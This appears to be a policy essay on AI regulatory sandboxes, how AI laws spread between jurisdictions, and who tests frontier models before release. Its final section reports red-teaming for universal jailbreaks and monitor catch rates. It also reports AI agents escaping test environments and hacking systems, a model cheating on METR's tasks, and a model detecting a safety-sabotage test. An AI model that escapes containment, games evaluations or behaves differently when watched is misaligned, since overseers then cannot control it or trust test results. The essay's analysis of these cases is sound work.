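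The delay leaves little time for learning. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which were also postponed, will apply from 2 December 2027. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will have four months before then, but a test in the FCA's sandbox usually takes six. Makers of products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will have a year before the rules apply to them.

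Requiring every jurisdiction to test is one way to address free-riding. Suppose the EU's 27 members are like the identical districts in the earlier example from Callander and Harstad's model, where a test succeeds with probability 0.6 and costs 0.3, and every district can copy any success.

| Number of tests | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| **One, if each country follows its own interest** | 15.9 |
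| **Five, the best number** | 25.2 |
| **Twenty-seven, one in each country** | 18.9 |

A test in every country would prevent free-riding, but most of the tests would be wasted. EU members would do better to divide the work, with one testing recruitment software and another medical tools, for example. The AI Act requires governments to provide a sandbox but not to run an informative test in it, and companies don't have to take part. Some members may therefore end up with empty sandboxes like those the World Bank found in finance.

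The EU's AI Act is more explicit about learning from sandboxes than Utah's agreement or the FCA's rules. It lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" as one of the sandboxes' aims, and national authorities have to report what they learned and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. As passed in 2024, the Act also leaves companies liable for any damage their tests cause, though authorities can't fine a company that follows the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith.

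The weak point is the final report on each company. Under the 2024 text, it becomes public only if both the company and the national authority agree. A company has more reason to agree if its product did well, so other governments would see mostly successes, as do outsiders who study China's pilots.

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes, covering innovative products in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and to build a shared culture of innovation. An EU recommendation can encourage governments to share results, but it isn't binding. A government embarrassed by a failed trial can ignore it and withhold the results, even though neighbouring governments often need those results most.

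A sandbox run by the EU itself would avoid part of this problem, because member states would share the cost and one body would hold the results. July's amendment allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to set one up for certain systems, with priority access for some smaller companies.

### Britain's AI Airlock

Utah suspends a rule to see whether a product can work safely without it, while the MHRA uses its AI Airlock to test how AI medical devices fare under the existing rules and to look for where those rules need to change. A pilot began in spring 2024. The second phase ran from April 2025 to spring 2026 and produced seven case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*.

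The participants included the companies Tortus, Numan, Panakeia and Octopath (MHRA, *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI*, 2025). They worked on regulatory problems such as software that changes after approval, AI diagnosis and monitoring products already in use (RQA, *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare*, 2026).

One finding relevant to products built on general-purpose models is that, without guardrails, devices that used generative AI started to do things beyond their intended purpose. For example, a tool approved for summarising a consultation may also suggest a diagnosis. Relying on another country's approval would then be risky, because the approval covers only the intended use.

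Updates make an AI product harder to approve than a medicine. A company can set out in advance how it plans to change its software and which tests each new version must pass. The Airlock's work also suggested that the pass marks should reflect what matters clinically. For example, a small fall in average accuracy may be harmless unless the errors are all missed cancers.

The MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. Like Doctronic's doctors, they had a commercial interest in the answers. An independent evaluation assessed how well the programme worked rather than repeating the companies' tests. Still, the MHRA published both the case studies and its own synthesis, so foreign regulators can read about individual products, which the FCA's confidentiality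 rules seldom allow.

The Airlock has influenced advice more than rules so far. Its programme report recommends changes to the regulation of AI medical devices, but it isn't formal guidance. The MHRA passed findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which Britain set up in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. According to Patient Safety Learning, the commission used them alongside polling, surveys and an open call for evidence. If new rules follow, it will be hard to tell how much the seven products influenced them.

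### The proposed SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would create a US federal sandbox. AI developers could obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years while they test and deploy their products.

The case for federal waivers is much the same as the one Utah's office makes for its own. Legislators wrote most rules before this technology existed, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. States can't solve that problem alone because they can't waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. Doctronic's trial therefore depends partly on the FDA keeping to that position, and a federal waiver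 would be more secure.

Critics think the bill has little to do with experiments. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Whether waivers produce evidence or only remove protections depends on what companies must measure and publish in return.

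The length of the waivers supports the critics' case. Utah's agreements last three years at most, and the office can end one at any time. A company that operates under a waiver for ten years will replace its AI models many times, and by the end it may have so many customers that regulators hesitate to enforce the old rule, as happened with Canada's cryptocurrency platforms. When one state runs a trial, the other 49 provide a comparison, as the United States did for Germany during the thalidomide disaster. A federal waiver that applied everywhere at once would expose more people and, without that comparison, make any harm harder to detect. Shorter waivers, limited at first to a few states, would address much of this objection and still give companies relief from federal rules.

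### Products, not frontier models

None of these trials in Utah or Britain tested a frontier model itself. A Utah agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks, and the Airlock tested medical devices. The EU's national sandboxes are for AI systems, which are products that may contain a general-purpose model. The AI Office's sandbox could come closer to testing one, because its coverage includes systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes any model that is still in research or development and has not reached the market.

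Testing a product shows how a model behaves behind that product's safeguards. A trial can check whether the hard stops in Doctronic's software prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs, but not whether the underlying model would help someone make a dangerous drug through another product. Utah could reasonably focus on typical users, because a patient who tricks the chatbot mostly endangers themselves. With a frontier model, a single skilled attacker may do more damage than thousands of ordinary users, and a sample of a few hundred patients is unlikely to include such an attacker.

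Sandboxes can also miss failures that many products share. Suppose ten companies each test a different product on 250 people, and all ten products use the same model. One flaw in the model, or one bad update, could affect every product, so the regulator may be wrong to treat the trials as ten separate pieces of evidence. A state that copies an approval a year later may also be admitting a product that no longer runs on the model used in the trial.

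Regulators could deal with that last problem with little effort by requiring each company to record which model and version its product used, publish that with the results, and repeat the main tests whenever the model changes. Finding out what the model can do outside the product requires testing the model itself, which developers and government institutes do separately from these sandboxes.

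## Who copied the first AI laws: the EU, Colorado and California

When a government passes the first law of its kind, others can wait to see whether it works before they write their own. They will learn little unless the law has been in force for a while and someone has measured its effects. Most governments that followed the first AI laws did not wait that long. The EU and Colorado changed their laws before the most demanding parts applied, and New York agreed to match California's law on frontier AI before that law took effect.

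### The EU's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. It bans a few uses and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment. The bans have applied since February 2025, and separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but about five weeks earlier the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave final approval to a delay. The rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as toys and lifts from 2 August 2028. The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. They made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

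Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an official European standard, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The EU had set a date for its rules before anyone had agreed how companies could show they were following them. Other governments can learn from that mistake without waiting for the rules to take effect.

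Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Nobody can yet measure what these demands achieve or cost. A government that wants a full year of results for recruitment software will have to wait until December 2028, more than four years after the EU published the Act.

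### Whether other countries follow Brussels

Supporters of the AI Act hoped it would set a global standard. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect", which resembles the California effect in car emissions. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two forms of this influence. Other governments may copy the EU's law, or companies may follow EU rules everywhere because a separate European version would cost too much. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, spread in both ways. It inspired laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

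Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat this success. Privacy law dealt with a familiar problem, while the risks of AI are so uncertain that governments have less reason to trust the first attempt to regulate them. The Act also consists largely of procedures and leaves many details open, so other countries have less of a finished standard to adopt. Crum thinks a theory called experimentalism fits better. In this theory, no single government sets the rules, and each tries its own approach, watches the others' results and copies selectively. Policies then converge on what works but still vary with local circumstances.

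South Korea is one of the clearest cases of a country taking a similar path. In December 2024 it passed a general AI law that puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses. The law took effect in January 2026, so South Korea may learn how such rules work before the EU does, even though the EU passed its law first.

Other signs of influence are mixed. In February 2025 China and all the EU's members backed a statement at an AI summit in Paris that echoed many of the Act's concerns, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). But citing a law takes much less effort than obeying it, and the figure leaves out every company that never mentions the Act.

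Experimentalism depends on governments having results to compare, and the EU has had none for high-risk systems. Colorado took an approach like the EU's and then abandoned it before either law had been tried. Under the Brussels effect, we would expect Colorado to keep its law, and under experimentalism, to change it only after some evidence had come in.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

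Colorado's Senate Bill 205, signed in May 2024, was the first American law to impose broad duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. National Law Review notes that, like the EU's Act, it targeted "high risk" systems. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly because of traits such as race or sex. Those using the software would also have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment.

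Governor Jared Polis signed the bill despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed, and legislators later moved its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn the law, and the US Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

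Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 189, on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the original law was due to start.

*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) explains that the replacement drops all three duties. From January 2027, companies must tell people when they use software that materially influences an important decision. Anyone the decision goes against can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. Companies can still be liable under the state's older anti-discrimination laws. The new law is broader in one way, because it covers even simple programs that only check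 whether an answer falls within an accepted range.

Other states have lost interest in Colorado's original approach. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it.

The states that waited gained by avoiding a lawsuit and a political fight. But they know no more than they did in 2024 about whether a duty of care reduces discrimination, or how much it costs companies. Colorado showed only how much opposition such a law attracts. The yearly assessments Colorado dropped were probably the part of the law most likely to reveal how often the software discriminates.

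### California's frontier law and its copies

California was the first state to regulate the developers of frontier models. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon.

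New York's legislature had written a different law, the RAISE Act. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and used at least a set number of operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments then aligned it with California's law.

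Those amendments, signed in March 2026, adopted California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law uses nearly the same definitions and thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* sets out what the three laws share, and the table compares them.

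| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| **Published plan for catastrophic risks** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Public report on each new frontier model** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reports of serious safety incidents to the state** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
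| **Yearly audit by an outside firm** | No | No | Yes |

The laws also differ in smaller ways. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York also gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write detailed rules, so its requirements could still diverge from California's. Illinois barred its cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

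Connecticut copied much less. According to Brennen, it adopted only the whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers, and left out the risk assessments, incident reports and audits. An employee could therefore warn officials about a danger that Connecticut law does not require the company to report.

### What the copying states could have known

California's law had not yet taken effect when Hochul agreed to change New York's. Illinois's legislature passed its bill in May 2026, only five months after California's law took effect. California's emergency services office is not due to publish its first yearly summary of reported incidents until 2027. Illinois legislators could see that the largest developers were still operating in California, but they had almost no evidence on whether the law had made anyone safer.

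The two states had another reason to use California's text. A law that repeats California's adds little work for developers, who have already done most of what it requires. Different definitions might have added much more work and given developers more reason to fight the bills. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Crowell & Moring conclude that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

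Pritzker seemed to want that result. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that, before signing the bill, the governor said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. A state with this aim has reason to copy a law quickly and gains little by waiting for results, since its influence on national policy comes from the number of states that agree.

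But uniform laws are harder to learn from. The three states regulate the same few companies in nearly the same way, so nobody can compare developers covered by California's law with similar ones covered by New York's. Any mistake in the shared text also affects all three states. For example, all three laws could miss a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation.

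The audits in Illinois are the most useful difference. They will check whether developers comply with the law, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements to publish the results. Illinois is therefore the first mover on audits, and California and New York can free-ride by reading the results at no cost. But they will have to wait, because the audit requirement doesn't start until January 2028. An audit may also find that a company followed its safety plan without showing that the plan was good enough.

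### Why chatbot laws spread further

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, have spread much faster. California and New York passed the first two in 2025. By 1 July 2026, legislators had introduced more than 100 further bills and enacted 14, according to Brennen. Republicans had full control of eight of the states that enacted them, and Democrats had full control of six. That mix is unusual because party control had become the best predictor of which states adopt each other's policies.

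Most of these laws build on the first two. They require companies to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to deal with risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican-backed bills are more likely to include strong age checks and parental supervision.

Legislators could not have had much evidence on how well the first two laws worked, because even if both had applied from the day they were signed, there would have been at most 18 months of results. Worry about children is a more likely reason they acted so quickly. Researchers may learn more from these laws in future, because the laws differ in ways that allow a comparison the frontier laws do not. If states collected the same figures on harm to young users, researchers could see whether there was less harm in states with strict age checks.

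States also have more to gain from copying a chatbot law than a frontier safety law. When California makes a developer publish its safety plan, people in Ohio can read it too, and if the developer makes its model safer, users in Ohio will probably get the safer version. Ohio can therefore free-ride on California's law. Chatbot rules are easier to limit to one state, because a company can check the ages of only its users in California. A state that wants this protection for its children may have to pass its own law.

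### Federal pressure on the states

Pressure from Washington could also explain why some AI laws spread and others did not. In 2025 Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order listed some kinds of law, including child safety laws, that the federal government should leave alone.

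Brennen found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025. Pressure may have caused some of that fall, but there are ordinary reasons too. Texas and three other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session.

The threat to broadband money doesn't explain much about which states enacted AI laws. States without a new law did have more of this funding on average ($921 million) than states with one ($742 million), as expected if the threat had deterred the states with the most to lose. But that difference depends on California, which was expected to pass a law later in the year. Counting it among the states with a new law would reverse the comparison, to $780 million for states without one and $874 million for states with one. Party loyalty to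 the president doesn't explain much either, since 61% of Republican-controlled states had enacted AI laws, against 69% of Democratic-controlled ones.

The evidence of federal influence is stronger for particular laws. Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in his order, and the Justice Department intervened weeks before the state replaced it. But the governor's doubts about the law and the attempts to amend it began before the order, so federal pressure probably sped up a retreat that was already under way.

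The order may also have steered states away from frontier models and towards chatbots, which fell under child safety. Brennen points out that child safety would have attracted attention anyway. New York and Illinois regulated frontier developers despite the administration's opposition, and Pritzker presented federal inaction as a reason to act.

### Whether strict rules drive companies away

Companies often warn that strict rules will push AI development elsewhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, set out what has to happen for that to be true, in a game with three steps:

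1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. Each company complies, leaves the market or evades the rule. Evasion means moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to customers in the country.
3. The government either tolerates evasion or extends its law to what companies do abroad.

The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some companies complying while others evade, or with companies leaving the market.

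Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns 100 from a market before dealing with a rule. Complying costs 30, but evading costs only 10 because the company just has to train its model in another country, so it will evade. If the government extends the law to models trained abroad, the risk of penalties may raise the cost of evasion to 50, and the company will comply. If both options cost more than 100, it will leave. A company that earns only 5 from a small state would leave rather than spend 30 on compliance, unless it already complied with the same rule in California. Copying a larger state's law therefore protects a small state from the threat that companies will leave, whether or not the law works.

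Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, even for digital products, partly because companies know that governments can respond. The EU's AI Act covers developers anywhere if their systems affect the EU market, so moving an office from Paris to London would not free a company from it. Copyright may still be a gap, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. That gives companies a reason to train their models elsewhere. Google similarly scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, while Europeans could use the service online.

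Apple and Meta chose not to release some of their latest AI models in Europe, blaming what they called unpredictable regulation. Both decisions came before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied in August 2025, so the Act's duties cannot have been the direct cause. The companies may have feared the coming rules, or been responding to Europe's privacy and competition laws. When a company withholds a product rather than relocating, European users lose the product's benefits, but no jobs have to move.

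Fighting a rule often costs a company less than leaving. Technology companies lobbied California's governor, who vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, and xAI sued Colorado. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if regulation went too far, but it still operates there. Relocation is harder to observe, because a company that builds its next laboratory in another country does not have to say that regulation was the reason.

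Surveys of companies' intentions are not much help. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, but Britain has no general AI law, so strict AI rules can't be the main explanation.

Governments may still weaken their rules because they believe the threat, or because they fear falling behind a rival country. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on the assumptions that a technological lead will last, that safety rules slow companies down greatly, and that getting ahead without them makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three, arguing that if each country removes its safeguards to outrun the others, all become exposed to dangerous systems and none keeps its lead for long.

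The best evidence concerns the first assumption. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, according to Abiri. That shows how quickly a rival can catch up, but Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a country could use even a short lead to gain a decisive advantage.

Some of Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow companies down is weaker. Companies in Britain's financial sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the FCA selects promising companies, so the difference may have little to do with regulation. China is a better example, because it has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and its developers have still caught up. The rules did cause delays at first, and Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE-Bot chatbot for about six months while regulators finished a security assessment. Once companies knew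 what documents to provide, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks.

California, New York and Illinois require less than China does. Developers must publish their plans and report incidents, but they do not need state approval before releasing a model. These laws are therefore unlikely to delay a release by close to six months, and a company would gain little by leaving those states.

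## Frontier models: who tests them and who relies on the results

Even the states that regulate frontier developers leave most pre-release testing to the developers, who get help from private groups and a few national governments. Every other government depends on what these testers find and publish. Waiting for others' results protects these governments less than it would with a medicine or a driverless taxi, because refusing to permit a frontier model does little to keep the risk out.

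### Why a ban doesn't keep the risk out

A frontier model is harder to keep out of a jurisdiction than a driverless car, because people use it over the internet and even its developer may not know who they are. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking connections from one country is easier than checking nationality, but users can get around a block by connecting through another country.

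A government has even less control once someone other than the developer holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Some developers publish their weights, and the others have to guard theirs against theft. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists access controls, monitoring and dedicated security teams among the company's defences.

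Attackers also don't need to be in the country they attack. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small companies with weak security, if it already had access to the network and someone told it to attack. A country that banned the model would not make its small companies any safer from attackers abroad using it, and would deprive their security staff of a tool for finding the weaknesses first.

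A model can cause harm before any government has permitted it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that year that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI describes a milder case from AISI's tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, given an impossible task, ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. An unreleased model may therefore put outsiders' computers at risk, including those in countries that are waiting for others to finish testing. The developer's host country has little reason to take such damage abroad into account, as with the smog in Cai and Treisman's example.

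### Who tests a model before release

Developers can put far more computing power into testing than most outsiders. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. Four private groups also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

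Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. If it caught each step independently at that rate, an attacker would get through three steps less than 1% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a technique that gets past the monitor at one step will probably get past it at the next.

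Three government bodies can test frontier models before or after release, and they differ in how they get access and what they can do about a bad result.

| | How it gets access | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** | Developers volunteer their models | Talks with the developer, or export controls from the Commerce Department, which runs the centre |
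| **UK AI Security Institute** | Developers agree to share their models | The developer fixes what the institute reports |
| **European Commission, through its AI Office** | The AI Act has given it the power to evaluate models since August 2026 | Limits on sale in the EU, or fines |

The American arrangements date from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). An earlier version reportedly gave the government 90 days, until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

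A month is long enough to find many flaws; AISI often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. But a month is much too short to reveal harms that build up over years of use. Chatham House adds that a check just before release does nothing to slow the company's work on the next model.

Unlike most governments that host few leading developers, the EU can demand evidence instead of waiting for someone to publish it. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The escaped agents may be an early test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission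 planned formal investigations. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the EU can act on a model once it is on sale, but not on experiments done before then.

### The models that Washington withdrew

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

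On 12 June, three days after Fable went on the market, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic has given a more detailed public account of the danger than the government has. The company tested other models and found that all of them, including some much weaker ones and Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable did not take that ability away from anyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Officials had not made the order public when Just Security published its *Legal Considerations Related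 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a wider American worry that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. An outsider can't tell whether officials had evidence of this risk from Fable or were acting on a general fear.

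The controls lasted less than three weeks. During that time, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it began the release with a preview for selected partners at the government's request. The table shows who could use each model.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 June** | Public | Selected partners | Not released |
| **12 June** | No customers | No customers | Not released |
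| **26 June** | No customers | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved partners |
| **1 July** | Public | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved partners |
| **9 July** | Public | Approved US organisations | Public |

When Mythos returned on 26 June, the Commerce Department's permission covered a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the organisations were American. The department lifted its controls on both models four days later, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos to partners abroad. On 11 July, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reported that only some "trusted" American organisations had Mythos.

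The EU's loss was the most visible. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that away within days. Chatham House presumed in early July that the EU would regain access, though the later report suggests it was still waiting. The restrictions also kept the models from safety institutes outside the United States, including some that might have checked the American findings.

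The restrictions on OpenAI's preview were less severe. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government approved each partner individually. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's order (Fortune, 2026). It also objected that such a process kept the best tools from users, including "global partners who need them" (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). But AISI had access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, so at least one foreign government could study the model while most companies could not use it.

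None of these countries chose to wait. A government that delays a driverless taxi service can end the delay when the evidence looks good, but in June Washington made that decision for everyone else. The delay also created an unusual risk, because American organisations with Mythos could use it to repair their software and foreign ones could not. The foreign organisations would therefore be less prepared if attackers gained similar abilities from another model or a stolen copy.

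### Whether the delays made the models safer

When users regained access to Fable 5 in July, it had a new safeguard. Anthropic had trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model produces. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

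The gain in safety was probably small, since the technique had exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. The new classifier also inconveniences ordinary users by blocking harmless coding requests more often. It may not have been what ended the dispute. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore can't tell from the case what they would have to fix to avoid the same order.

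There is better evidence that delay helped with GPT-5.6. The four private groups began attacking the model on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so they were still working when the preview opened on 26 June. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch. In its own tests, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search at first completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The public, who got the model in July, were probably better protected than they would have been with a full release in June.

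It's harder to say how much of this came from the government's request. OpenAI had started the outside testing more than three weeks before the preview and might have waited for the results anyway. It already described the safeguards as "our most robust yet" in the card it published with the preview, and it repeated the phrase in the July card. CAISI ran more tests in between, but neither CAISI nor OpenAI has shown which improvements, if any, came from them.

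### What other governments can learn

AISI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how useful a published test can be. According to the model's card, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. Without these findings, OpenAI's statement in the same card that it dealt with everything the private groups found would suggest that the safeguards were finished. A hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Lima can conclude from AISI's findings that it should not rely on OpenAI's safeguards to stop attackers.

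AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its monitoring system. Real attackers can't, so the safeguards would be harder for them to break. AISI's simulated networks were also smaller and simpler than those of real companies, which made them easier to attack. OpenAI wrote the summaries of these findings and left out details that might help attackers.

A model's behaviour can make a test unreliable. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete alone, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR did not consider the model's result reliable. When AISI tested whether the same model would sabotage safety research, the model showed signs of having detected the test in 3.2% of one set of samples and 9% of another. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. The OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing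 the AI evaluation gap* cites an international panel's warning that tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world.

In one respect, though, test results for frontier models apply elsewhere more easily than those for driverless cars. London's streets differ from San Francisco's, but a developer can offer the same model in both cities. A weakness that AISI finds in Britain is likely to exist in Brazil too if the developer serves the same version with the same safeguards. A follower therefore needs to know exactly which version the testers used, as would a state that copied Utah's chatbot approval.

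By contrast, in early November the US administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the nominally voluntary arrangements work as a licensing system in practice. Other governments can see that Washington has cleared a model, but not which dangers officials tested for, how hard they tried to find them, or what result would have stopped the release.

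In the earlier example of two governments, a government that could study its neighbour's trial did slightly better by waiting a year (45) than by permitting the system at once (44). If the neighbour hides its results, the waiting government gives up a year's benefits and learns nothing. It then has to run the trial itself, with the same risk of 12 in first-year harm, so waiting is worth only (90 − 12) / 2 = 39, which is less than permitting the system at once.

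Outsiders can learn something from a clearance, since officials would presumably have stopped a model that failed badly. But a clearance reflects American priorities, and an official who worries mainly about Chinese military intelligence may clear a model without checking how well it writes scams in Swahili. To catch similar gaps, Britain's medicines regulator receives the first regulator's unredacted assessment, which shows what that regulator did and didn't examine.

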